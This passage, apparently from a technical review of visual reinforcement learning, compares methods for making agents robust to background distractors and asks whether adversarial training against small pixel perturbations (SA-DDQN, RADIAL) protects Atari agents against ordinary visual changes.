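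*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces saliency-guided Q-networks, which use masks to train the encoder but do not mask the agent's input. Grooten and colleagues explain that the method measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the critic's estimate. It keeps the most influential pixels, usually the top 2% to 5% (2% of an 84-by-84 image is about 141 pixels), and trains an extra network to reproduce that selection from the encoder's output.

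The researcher has to choose this percentage, and Grooten and colleagues report that results can depend heavily on it. The extra network also adds about 25% to the agent's parameters, compared with 0.2% for MaDi. This method scored an average of 778 in their tests with a video in the sky.

The pixels that most influence an agent may not be relevant to the task. In Song and colleagues' experiments with Sonic the Hedgehog, the most influential pixels included the timer and the clouds, so a mask based on influence would have kept both.

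### When the mask hides something the task needs

In the reacher task with a video background, TIA treated the arm's position as noise and the background as signal, according to the project page for *Denoised MDPs*. TIA only requires its distractor model to contain no information about the reward. The arm probably ended up in that model because the reward depends on the arm's distance from a randomly placed target, and the arm's position alone reveals little about that distance. Denoised MDP kept both the arm and the target in x, the part of its state used for control. Its theory requires this because the target's effect on the reward depends on where the arm is.

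Splitting the scene only by what the agent can control is riskier. Iso-Dream (Pan, Zhu and colleagues) learns controllable and uncontrollable changes in separate branches of a world model. In its driving example, other cars belong in the uncontrollable branch, so an agent that discarded that branch would drive into them. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses a similar split to learn from recordings without rewards, and the agent receives its goal as an image. According to the paper, the split works well for background pixels and noise but cannot handle something that blocks the view of the task.

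A person can also choose the wrong mask. In their main cheetah experiment, Kim and colleagues marked the cheetah's body as relevant but not the ground. The agent did worse than DreamerV3 on a plain background, probably because the cheetah's movement depends on contact with the ground. When they added the ground to the mask, the agent learned faster and closed most of the gap.

Random masks can fail in the same way. HRSSM did slightly worse than RePo and DeepMDP on the cart-and-pole task, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the masked blocks sometimes hid the thin pole.

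Grooten and colleagues call a pixel a distraction if changing it alone never changes the best action or its value. Every pixel of a leg could meet this definition, because when one pixel changes, the others still show the leg's position. Masking them all, however, would remove the leg. MaDi avoids this problem in practice because the critic's error depends on the whole masked image.

### Does pretrained vision help?

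Segmentation Dreamer shows one way pretrained vision can help a reinforcement learning agent. Its segmentation models needed only a few examples because they had already learned from large collections of ordinary pictures, though one example was not enough to outline the small arm and target in the reacher task. Better masks usually led to higher returns. Lyu and colleagues examined PIE-G, which uses a pretrained encoder, and it also generalized well after reinforcement learning.

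The evidence from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy recorded actions, is less favourable. Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) built *DMC-VB*, a large dataset of recorded DeepMind Control episodes with still and moving distractors. It covers movement and navigation, includes recordings from skilled and unskilled agents, and pairs each image with the true state. Pretraining an encoder on these recordings generally did not improve the policies, and agents that received images did much worse than those that received the true state. Pretraining helped when expert recordings were scarce and the encoder could also learn from less skilled behaviour. These results don't contradict the findings for PIE-G, whose encoder learned from photographs rather than robot recordings.

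In *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent that splits its encoding into separate factors (disentanglement). A form of associative memory then maps unfamiliar values of a factor to values known from training. The agent used no pretraining or altered images, yet it transferred to difficult visual changes, which suggests that an encoder can gain some robustness from its structure alone.

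Vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into robot actions, have far more pretraining. Most of them first learn by imitation. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared further imitation with reinforcement learning on a simulated pick-and-place task. Reinforcement learning made the model better at handling unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar instructions and changed starting positions, but the two kinds of training gave similar results under new textures and visual noise. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve how such a model acts in a scene more than its robustness to changes in the scene's appearance.

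## Which remedy does best when they are tested side by side?

In the two broadest recent comparisons, VIGOR did best when agents trained on clean images, and VIBES did best when agents trained with distractors. Neither comparison tested both methods, so they do not show which is better.

### Training on clean images

Park and colleagues (October 2026) trained nine kinds of agent without distractors, ten times on each task, and then tested them on seven kinds of visual change. These were new colours for the body or background, a background video, a small camera shift, and changes to the light's position, colour or movement. The table gives average returns on six DeepMind Control tasks and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite.

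| Method | Approach | DeepMind Control | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | World model, photograph overlays, consistency losses | 778 | 132 |
| Spectrum random masking | Removal of random frequency bands | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | Strong augmentation with clean targets | 726 | 83 |
| SimGRL | Shifted picture overlays | 710 | 40 |
| HRSSM | World model, random masking, bisimulation loss | 663 | 45 |
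| DreamerV3 | World model with image reconstruction | 635 | 64 |
| DrQ-v2 | Small random shifts | 626 | 41 |
| Dr. G | Contrastive world model, photograph overlays | 624 | 54 |
| TD-MPC2 | World model with no robustness measure | 599 | 40 |

On DeepMind Control, the top four methods all train on strongly altered images, but this isn't enough by itself, since Dr. G does the same and ranks eighth. Using a world model doesn't determine rank either, because TD-MPC2 ranks last while VIGOR, which builds on it, ranks first. The version of VIGOR built on DreamerV3 averages 768 and beats every other agent, including the main version, on five of the six tasks. It does not lead overall because it scores only 458 on the finger task.

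The finger task also distorts the ranking of DreamerV3, which scores 268 there. Without that task, DreamerV3 averages 709 and moves up from sixth place to fourth, while HRSSM averages 649. Park and colleagues' results for the DreamerV3 version of VIGOR vary so much on this task that they suspect some training runs failed, and a failed run is weak evidence of how well an agent copes with new scenery.

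A high average score also doesn't mean that an agent loses little when the visuals change. On the cheetah task, SimGRL scores 206 with a standard deviation of only 26 across all the tests, so new visuals hardly affect it. DreamerV3 runs faster, scoring 364, but its standard deviation is 281. SimGRL also does best on the hardest background videos, with a normalized score of about 0.79, compared with about 0.05 for TD-MPC2. That result matters more than the overall average to someone worried mainly about moving backgrounds.

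### Low scores on the robot-arm tasks

All the methods score poorly on the robot-arm tasks, and their ranking changes. SimGRL drops from fourth to eighth, while DreamerV3 rises from sixth to fourth. One task, fitting a peg into a hole, accounts for more than 60% of every method's average. On the other three (opening a door, fitting a nut and lifting a cube), VIGOR averages 65 and TD-MPC2 averages 1.

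VIGOR's average score is 44% higher than that of spectrum random masking, but much of that lead comes from a minority of very high scores. When Park and colleagues discard the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, the lead shrinks to 16%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On DeepMind Control the lead is 3%, but the intervals do not overlap.

Some agents had learned little before the visuals changed. Park and colleagues counted how many training episodes each method needed to reach a quarter of TD-MPC2's final return on the robot-arm tasks. VIGOR needed 655 episodes on average. HRSSM did not reach that level within 2,000 episodes, and SimGRL almost never did, so their low scores mostly reflect slow learning. TD-MPC2 learned the tasks quickly but lost most of its ability when the visuals changed.

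### Training with distractors

Freed and colleagues (November 2026) trained the agents for 500,000 steps on the easy dynamic setting of the Distracting Control Suite. The table leaves out four methods that scored between 173 and 343.

| Method | Average return | Training runs per task | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 5 | Freed and colleagues |
| HRSSM | 599 | 5 | Freed and colleagues |
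| CoRe | 586 | 10 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| CURL | 391 | 10 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 5 | Freed and colleagues |
| SAC with RAD | 270 | 5 | Stone and colleagues |
| DBC | 68 | 5 | Freed and colleagues |

The three leading methods all keep a memory from one step to the next and learn by predicting encodings instead of reconstructing the image. The choice of method matters far more here than in the zero-shot test, where the worst agent's score was 77% of the best agent's. But the table includes none of the strong-augmentation methods that led the zero-shot test, so it cannot show whether they would do badly when distractors are present from the start.

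Much of VIBES's lead comes from the reacher task, where it scores 930 and CoRe scores 340. Without that task, VIBES averages 655, CoRe 635 and HRSSM 599, so the lead over CoRe falls from 115 points to 19. Reacher is also the only task on which VIBES has a statistically significant advantage over HRSSM, although its advantage in overall average is significant too. On the walking task, VIBES scores 574, significantly below both CoRe (744) and CURL (678).

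The 500,000-step cut-off also affects the result. When Srivastava and colleagues trained CoRe for a million steps in the same setting, its average rose from 586 to 722. The table therefore reflects both how fast the agents learn amid distractors and how well they can eventually perform.

### Capacity in place of invariance

Freed and colleagues also compared returns on the cube-lifting and tap-turning tasks from the Realistic ManiSkill benchmark, which uses static indoor scenes as backgrounds. The scores marked with an asterisk come from Sun and colleagues.

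| Method | Learned parameters (millions) | Lifting a cube | Turning a tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 | 757 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 | 435 | 105 |
| HRSSM* | 11.0 | 284 | 278 |
| TIA* | 13.8 | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised MDP* | 7.5 | 155 | 71 |
| RePo* | 1.7 | 83 | 92 |

The results for the two sizes of DreamerV3 support the earlier suggestion that more capacity can make up for an encoding that records the background. Enlarging the model raised its return on the tap task from 105 to 851. VIBES needs less capacity. It has 3.3 million parameters, and more than half of them belong to the adversary, which is used only during training.

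Motionless backgrounds probably help, because they add nothing new to predict after the first frame. With moving distractors, a DreamerV3 of the same nominal size averaged only 277. The contrast suggests that motion matters but doesn't prove it, because the tasks also differ and the Distracting Control Suite changes the colours and camera too.

The large DreamerV3 also had more experience than VIBES. Both received about 100,000 training updates, but DreamerV3 collected 203,000 steps of interaction in that time and VIBES collected 100,000, so some of DreamerV3's strong performance may come from the extra data. The extra data cannot explain the difference between the two sizes of DreamerV3, which had the same training budget.

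### The two methods in both comparisons

Only DreamerV3 and HRSSM appear in both main comparisons, which have five DeepMind Control tasks in common.

| Task | DreamerV3, zero-shot | HRSSM, zero-shot | DreamerV3, trained with distractors | HRSSM, trained with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 734 | 658 | 339 | 651 |
| Cheetah | 364 | 324 | 309 | 454 |
| Finger | 268 | 735 | 33 | 688 |
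| Reacher | 759 | 571 | 332 | 598 |
| Walker | 796 | 775 | 547 | 611 |

In the zero-shot test, DreamerV3 scores highest on every task except the finger task. When the agents train with distractors, HRSSM scores highest on all five. This is consistent with DreamerV3 learning less well when it has to reconstruct a busy background, which happens only when distractors are present in training.

Model size complicates the comparison, however. The DreamerV3 in Park and colleagues' test has a recurrent state of 8,192 numbers, which is too large for a model with about ten million parameters, so it must be much bigger than the one Freed and colleagues used. Given how much size mattered on the tap task, a larger DreamerV3 might also have done better amid moving distractors.

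Two shared methods are too few to show how well the full ranking would carry over from one regime to the other. On Realistic ManiSkill, where the agents also train with distractors, the large DreamerV3 beats HRSSM on both tasks, so the ranking of these two methods can change even within one regime.

### Scores copied from other papers

Freed and colleagues copied the scores for CoRe, CURL and SAC with RAD from earlier papers. These scores are comparable only if the earlier tests used the same difficulty and the same kind of videos.

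Srivastava and colleagues tested CoRe and CURL under matching conditions. For both methods, they used the same strength of colour and camera changes, with four training videos and four different test videos. They also held each chosen action for the same number of simulator steps, a number that affects how hard a task is to learn.

The match is less certain for SAC with RAD. Stone and colleagues used the same difficulty and number of training videos, but they mention unseen test videos only in a separate experiment. Freed and colleagues describe all the scores in their table as results on unseen videos. If Stone and colleagues tested on the training videos, their agents had an easier test, and the true gap between SAC and VIBES is wider than the table shows.

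On Realistic ManiSkill, Freed and colleagues used the environment that Sun and colleagues released, with the same pool of scenes. They do not report how many interactions the copied scores are based on, which matters because DreamerV3 and VIBES differed by a factor of two.

DBC's results show that comparing published scores can mislead when the background videos differ. On the cart-and-pole task with only the background changing, DBC's published score after 500,000 steps is 650 with driving videos. Srivastava and colleagues ran the published code with two videos from DAVIS, the collection that the Distracting Control Suite uses, and DBC scored 198 after the same number of steps. CoRe scores 578 with the same two DAVIS videos, so DBC appears better than CoRe when their published scores are compared, but does far worse when both use the same videos. Across the five tasks with both kinds of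 result, DBC averages 472 with driving videos and 193 with DAVIS videos.

Even the number of training videos can change which method scores higher. Srivastava and colleagues compared CoRe with PSE, a 2021 method related to bisimulation that treats two images as similar if the best actions from then on are similar. When the agents trained with two background videos, PSE averaged 734 on unseen videos and CoRe averaged 665. With 60 training videos, CoRe averaged 855 and PSE averaged 719.

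### Comparisons run by a competitor

In both main comparisons, the researchers who ran the tests had also developed the winning method. Park and colleagues took some sensible precautions, using code from the original authors or an established benchmark, keeping the published values for method-specific settings, and excluding methods whose scores they could not roughly reproduce.

But those settings came from other experiments, whereas VIGOR may have been tuned on this one. Park and colleagues compared four proportions of overlaid images by their zero-shot scores, on tasks that also appear in the main comparison. If they used those scores to choose the proportion, VIGOR had an advantage over the other methods. Even a little extra tuning could matter, because VIGOR's lead over spectrum random masking is only 26 points on DeepMind Control and 0.3 points on the cart-and-pole task. The comparison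 also leaves out PIE-G and MaDi, which did well in earlier zero-shot tests.

Freed and colleagues used AI coding assistants to implement competing methods and checked the code themselves. Their average of 68 for DBC looks surprisingly low, since Stone and colleagues reported 98 for SAC without even random cropping. DBC may be unsuited to these distractors, or this implementation may need different settings.

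Methods often look weaker when someone else tests them, as RePo did on the cube and tap tasks. Dr. G did very well in its creators' tests but finished just behind DrQ-v2 in Park and colleagues' comparison. The test conditions differed, so these reversals do not prove that the original results were wrong, but they are a reason to expect that the leads of VIGOR and VIBES will shrink when others test them.

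Some earlier studies offer a partial check because they were not written to promote a rival method. DBC also came last in Luo and colleagues' tests, which makes its last place here more believable. DeepMDP did well in those tests but appears in neither of the main comparisons. SVEA came third on DeepMind Control in Park and colleagues' test but almost never succeeded in KAGE-Bench, even when the scenery did not change.

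## Does training against worst-case pixel noise protect against ordinary visual change?

None of the comparisons in the last section includes an agent trained to withstand worst-case pixel noise. Research on such agents has developed largely separately since 2017, when researchers first showed that changes to input images too slight for a person to notice could make a trained agent fail. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by teaching the agent to keep its choices stable under the worst small change within a fixed bound. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to make agents robust to unknown changes in their environment as well as to attacks. That robustness may not extend to a new background or a brighter picture, because both change the image far more than the bound allows.

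### A ball of nearly identical images

The bound defines a set of images called an ℓp ball. If s is the clean image and ε the radius, the ball is

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖_p ≤ ε }

The value of p determines how to measure the size of a change. With p = 2, the size is the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values. With p = ∞, it is the largest change in any single pixel, so every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time. The experiments below use p = ∞, and those on the Atari games train with ε = 1/255. This lets each pixel change by at most one level on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, so a pixel with a value of 100 can change only to 99 or 101.

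Such small changes can matter because there are so many pixels. An Atari agent's greyscale image has 84 × 84 = 7,056. Suppose the agent's preference for one action over another is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights of +1 or −1. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by one level and lower all the others, which changes the sum by 7,056. If each pixel instead goes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically changes by about √7,056 = 84. Training with random noise therefore prepares an agent poorly for the worst case.

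### SA-DDQN: keep the preferred action

Most agents in this research are versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the Q-value of each joystick action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Double DQN uses two networks to counteract overestimation of Q-values.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that attacking an agent during training, so that it learns from the altered images, is an unreliable defence. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent attacked on half of its training frames scored 10.1 on clean images and −21 under attack.

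They instead added a penalty to the usual training loss of double DQN. They call the method SA-DQN, and later work also calls it SA-DDQN. For each image in a batch, it has three steps:

1. Find the action a* that the agent prefers on the clean image.
2. Search the ball for the image on which some other action has the largest lead over a*.
3. Penalize that lead, and stop once a* is ahead by a small margin c everywhere in the ball.

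As a formula, the penalty is

R = Σ_s max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Suppose the agent values moving up at 5.0 and moving down at 4.6 on the clean image, so a* is up. On the worst image in the ball, the values are 4.7 for up and 4.9 for down. The agent would move down, and the penalty is 4.9 − 4.7 = 0.2. With c = 0.1, training continues to reduce the penalty until the value of moving up exceeds the value of moving down by at least 0.1 on every image in the ball.

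Step 2 is difficult because the ball contains too many images to check. One version of the method searches for a bad image by following the network's gradients, but it can miss the worst one. Another, convex relaxation, replaces the network with a simpler function that gives an upper limit on the rival action's lead over the preferred one. If this limit is below zero, no image in the ball can change the preferred action.

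### RADIAL: bounds on the Q-values

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which also uses such limits but takes into account how much worse a wrong choice would be. RADIAL computes the limits by interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with a range of values and follows the ranges through the network. For example, take two pixels with values of 0.5 and 0.2 that can each change by up to 0.1, and a unit that multiplies them by 2 and −3 and adds the results. The unit's output is normally 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. It can change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.9. The next layer starts from that range, and the last layer gives a lower and an upper bound on the Q-value of every action.

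Let a be the action taken and y another action. RADIAL first measures how much worse y is on the clean image:

D(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))

It then measures how far the two ranges overlap, with a safety margin of half of D:

O(y) = max(0, Q_upper(s, y) − Q_lower(s, a) + D(y)/2)

The adversarial loss is the sum of D(y) · O(y) over the other actions. Training minimizes a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary one.

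If action a is worth 5 and action y is worth 4, then D = 1. With a lower bound of 4.3 for a and an upper bound of 4.6 for y, the overlap is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the loss is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If y were worth 4.9 and its upper bound were 5.5, D would be 0.1. The overlap would rise to 1.2 + 0.05 = 1.25, but the loss would fall to 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. Confusing two almost equally good actions does little harm, so RADIAL hardly penalizes it.

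Both methods work as designed. Oikarinen and colleagues trained both kinds of robust agent with a bound of one level, then attacked every frame and recorded the following average scores over 20 episodes.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DDQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
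| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | SA-DDQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |

### What a certificate promises

The same calculations can certify a trained agent's decisions one at a time. A certificate for one image guarantees that no change to that image within the ball alters the agent's preferred action. It does not guarantee that the action is good or apply to other images. Zhang and colleagues certified every action their agent took in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

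In Pong, Oikarinen and colleagues could also guarantee the score, because an agent whose actions never change plays exactly the same game. They consider this impossible for most tasks, because one changed action leads to images the agent would not otherwise have seen, where further actions may change, and the number of possible games grows exponentially with their length. They instead estimate the worst case by assuming that the agent always takes the worst action its bounds do not rule out. Under this assumption, SA-DDQN scores 0 in RoadRunner and RADIAL scores 45,770. They also avoid the common term "certified defense", which they consider misleading because the training cannot provide certificates for unseen data.

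Zhang and colleagues did prove a general limit on the loss of return. Let D be the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities on a clean image and on any image in its ball, and let r be the largest possible reward. The discounted return then falls by at most

2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · r · D

For a DQN agent, D is 0 if the preferred action never changes and 1 if it changes at least once. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, the limit in the second case is 19,802, but the discounted return cannot exceed 100. The theorem is therefore informative for a DQN agent only if the preferred action stays the same in every state.

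Ordinary visual changes far exceed the bound on pixel noise used in training. Brightening the whole picture by 20 levels changes every pixel by 20 times the bound. Replacing a black background with mid-grey changes each of its pixels by 128, and replacing it with a video can easily change many of them by 100 or more. Even sliding the picture sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, can far exceed the bound. If a paddle with a brightness of 230 stands against a background of 80, some pixels along its edges change by 150.

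A one-level certificate does not cover any of these changes, but the agent may still cope with them. Agents trained with RADIAL withstood attacks five times as large as those they had trained for. Only experiments can show whether this extra robustness extends to changes in brightness or scenery.

### Korkmaz's tests on Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argued that adversarial training can make agents less robust to ordinary changes. The study compared SA-DDQN and RADIAL with vanilla-trained double DQN agents, which have no robustness measure. It altered every image that the agents saw in one of six ways:

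- Brightness and contrast: each pixel value x becomes αx + β.
- Blur: each pixel takes the median value of a small square around it.
- Rotation by a few degrees.
- A shift of one or two pixels.
- A slight change of perspective, which moves the corners of the picture by up to three pixels.
- Compression artefacts like those in a low-quality JPEG file.

The changes do not depend on the agent, so nobody needs access to its network to produce them. Korkmaz measured the damage as

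impact = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

An agent whose Pong score falls from its usual 21 to 0 has an impact of 21 / 42 = 0.5, and one that falls to −21, the lowest possible score, has an impact of 1.

The first experiment used only vanilla-trained agents, in five games. The simple changes often did as much damage as an attack computed for each agent, and sometimes more. In JamesBond, changing brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.913, compared with 0.451 for the computed attack.

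Korkmaz then applied the same settings to the adversarially trained agents in two of the games. The table gives average impacts over ten runs.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: vanilla | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
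| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In 32 of the 36 cases the impact is above 0.95, so nearly every agent collapses and the results differ little between agents. They therefore don't show that adversarial training makes agents more fragile. The settings were already strong enough to break the vanilla-trained agents. In Pong, for example, α is 1.7 and β is 40, which turns a pixel value of 100 into 210. The one large difference favours adversarial training, since in BankHeist blur hardly affects SA-DDQN but ruins the vanilla-trained agent's performance.

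The case against adversarial training therefore rests on a second set of results, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Over a wide range of strengths, the adversarially trained agents lost more performance than the vanilla-trained ones. The clearest example is brightness, where shifts of 3.1 to 20 levels caused almost total collapse in the adversarially trained agent but had a negligible effect on the vanilla-trained one. These results did not include blur, the change that SA-DDQN had resisted best.

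The lower end of that range is surprising given the earlier attack results. Oikarinen and colleagues searched for damaging images among those that change each pixel by at most 3 levels, which include a uniform shift of 3 levels. Both SA-DDQN and RADIAL kept nearly all of their scores in Pong and BankHeist. At 5 levels, only SA-DDQN in Pong collapsed. If Korkmaz's agents were similar, a collapse just above 3 levels would be plausible for SA-DDQN in Pong and unexpected in the other three cases. However, the search does not always find the worst image, and separately trained agents can differ a great deal.

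The ten runs may not capture that variation, because Korkmaz calls them independent runs, which could mean ten episodes played by one trained agent. The study also did not replace the background or play a video behind the game, so it provides no direct evidence about the distractors used in most of the research described so far.

### An independent test

Sun, Liu and colleagues repeated four of Korkmaz's changes in Pong and Freeway, a game of crossing a busy road (*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They also tested DMBP, a defence that uses an image-generating model to reconstruct the true image from recent history before the agent acts. On clean images, DQN scores 21 in Pong and about 34 in Freeway.

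| Change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DDQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DDQN does better than DQN in five of the eight cases, equally badly in one and worse in two. Two of the five improvements, for blur and rotation in Pong, are too small to matter in practice. The most striking result is for brightness and contrast in Pong, where SA-DDQN keeps about three-quarters of its range and DQN collapses. In Korkmaz's table both agents collapse under this change, perhaps because the two studies applied it at different strengths or because their agents differed.

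Sun and colleagues cite these changes as evidence that methods such as SA-DDQN are brittle. Their figures support that, but plain DQN is usually at least as brittle. It does better only under rotation and shift in Freeway. The test does not repeat Korkmaz's gradual increase in brightness, so it cannot confirm or refute the strongest finding against adversarial training.

DMBP has the highest score in every row, although its image model was trained only on clean images. For larger rotations and shifts, the researchers trained the model further on randomly rotated or shifted images, and the agent then scored about 20 in Pong with rotations and about 19 with shifts. Training on the relevant kind of change helped, as it did with data augmentation.

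Sun and colleagues also argue that existing defences look strong mainly because attacks limited to small pixel changes barely alter what an image shows. They tested larger changes that alter the content, such as removing a pedestrian from a driving scene. SA-DDQN's results were again mixed. When one version of the attack altered every frame, SA-DDQN scored 19.4 in Freeway, compared with 1.2 for DQN, but only 5.4 in a driving simulator, compared with 9.8 for DQN. However, a missing pedestrian is not a distractor, because the agent needs to know that the pedestrian is there.

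### Does the sensitivity move to low frequencies?

Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial training makes an agent less sensitive to fine detail (high spatial frequencies) but more sensitive to broad changes (low spatial frequencies). A uniform change in brightness has a spatial frequency of zero because it is the same everywhere in the image.

The weighted sum from earlier shows how this could happen. With random weights of +1 and −1, a worst-case change of one level per pixel moves the sum by 7,056. Brightening every pixel by 20 levels typically moves it by about 20 × 84 = 1,680, because the positive and negative weights largely cancel. So a vanilla-trained agent could cope with a brightness shift of 20 levels and still fail under a worst-case change of one level.

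Now suppose that adversarial training shrinks every weight to 0.2 but gives them all the same sign. The worst one-level change moves the sum by 0.2 × 7,056 ≈ 1,411, a fifth of its previous effect. But brightening the picture by 20 levels moves the sum by about 28,200, 17 times as much as before, because none of the weights' effects cancel. The agent has become more robust inside the ball and much less robust to changes in brightness. Real networks are not simple sums, and these weights are invented, so the example shows only that the explanation is possible.

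The main evidence comes from *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), which computed the smallest image changes that made agents switch actions in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, then measured how much of each change lay at each spatial frequency. The changes were concentrated at lower frequencies for SA-DDQN agents than for vanilla-trained agents.

All of these changes were smaller than one level, the bound that SA-DDQN trains for. A valid certificate guarantees that no change within the bound will alter the agent's action, and Zhang and colleagues had certified every action in Freeway. Since a certificate applies only to one network and one image, the two studies must have used different agents or different images.

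The 2021 study also set pixels to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the agent's resulting choice was, by the agent's own estimate. In RoadRunner, the vanilla-trained agent was most sensitive to part of the screen that its character cannot reach. In Freeway, it was sensitive to the area where its character moves, while the pixels that affected SA-DDQN formed a regular grid with no clear relation to the game. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates an agent's weak points from the features that matter to the task. If so, it does not teach the agent to ignore irrelevant pixels, and may sometimes make the agent more sensitive to them.

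The blur results fit the frequency explanation. Blur removes fine detail, so it should do less harm to an agent that depends on broad patterns, and SA-DDQN resists blur better than vanilla-trained agents in BankHeist, Freeway and, slightly, Pong. Compression also removes fine detail, but its results fit less well, since SA-DDQN does only slightly better than the vanilla-trained agent in BankHeist and slightly worse in Pong.

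A later study, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), looked for the single direction of change to which an agent is most sensitive across many images, rather than the smallest harmful changes. For SA-DDQN, the frequencies in that direction were more evenly spread than for vanilla-trained agents, which is not the same as a shift towards low frequencies. Adversarially trained agents remained sensitive, but to different parts of the image. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more from one moment to the next.

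This explanation is plausible for brightness but unproven, because none of these studies changed an agent's sensitivity to low frequencies and then measured the effect on its score. If it is correct, new backgrounds should also cause trouble, since replacing a black background with a bright one changes large areas of the picture at once. These experiments did not test that.

### New levels and ordinary photographs

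Oikarinen and colleagues tested how RADIAL affects performance on unseen levels in three games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. They trained agents on 200 levels with PPO, either alone or with RADIAL, then tested them on the full range of levels. The table gives average scores without any attack.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, full range | RADIAL, training levels | RADIAL, full range |
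|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.20 | 26.09 | 28.03 | 26.08 |
| CoinRun | 8.31 | 6.65 | 7.12 | 6.66 |
| Jumper | 8.69 | 4.22 | 6.59 | 3.85 |

RADIAL has a smaller generalization gap in all three games, but only because it scores lower on the training levels. It does no better than plain PPO on the full range of levels. Its robustness to pixel noise carries over to the full range. Under an attack of 5 intensity levels in Fruitbot, it scores 25.81 there, while plain PPO scores 8.51. New levels change the layout as well as the scenery, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distractors, but it gives no sign that resistance to noise helps an agent cope with unfamiliar scenes.

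The evidence from image classification is more encouraging. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) took a classifier adversarially trained with a bound of 2 levels and tested it on small photographs with 15 ordinary kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, which included standard training, and beat the second-best, another form of adversarial training, by 3.69 percentage points. Adversarial training with a small bound can therefore help with some changes that exceed the bound. But the average can hide losses on a few kinds of corruption, and corrupting a photograph is different from replacing its background. A classifier also makes each decision separately, whereas an agent's mistake affects the images it sees next.

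Neither the SA-DDQN team nor the RADIAL team is known to have published a reply to Korkmaz. But Oikarinen and colleagues, who developed RADIAL, had already acknowledged the main limitation, which is that their method does not address changing environmental conditions. They left brightness and contrast to future work and warned that words such as "robustness" could mislead non-experts.

### No shared test with the other remedies

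No known study directly compares adversarially trained agents with agents trained using data augmentation or bisimulation on the same benchmark. The baselines that Yuan and colleagues describe for RL-ViGen include augmentation, contrastive and saliency methods, but no adversarially trained agent. This is partly because image-based tests of adversarial training mostly use Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, while most research on distractors uses continuous movement tasks. The SA-DDQN experiments included continuous movement tasks, but the agents in those tasks received positions and speeds instead of images. Some newer defences treat the attacker as an opponent in a game, but Sun and colleagues consider that these require too much computation for image input without further work.

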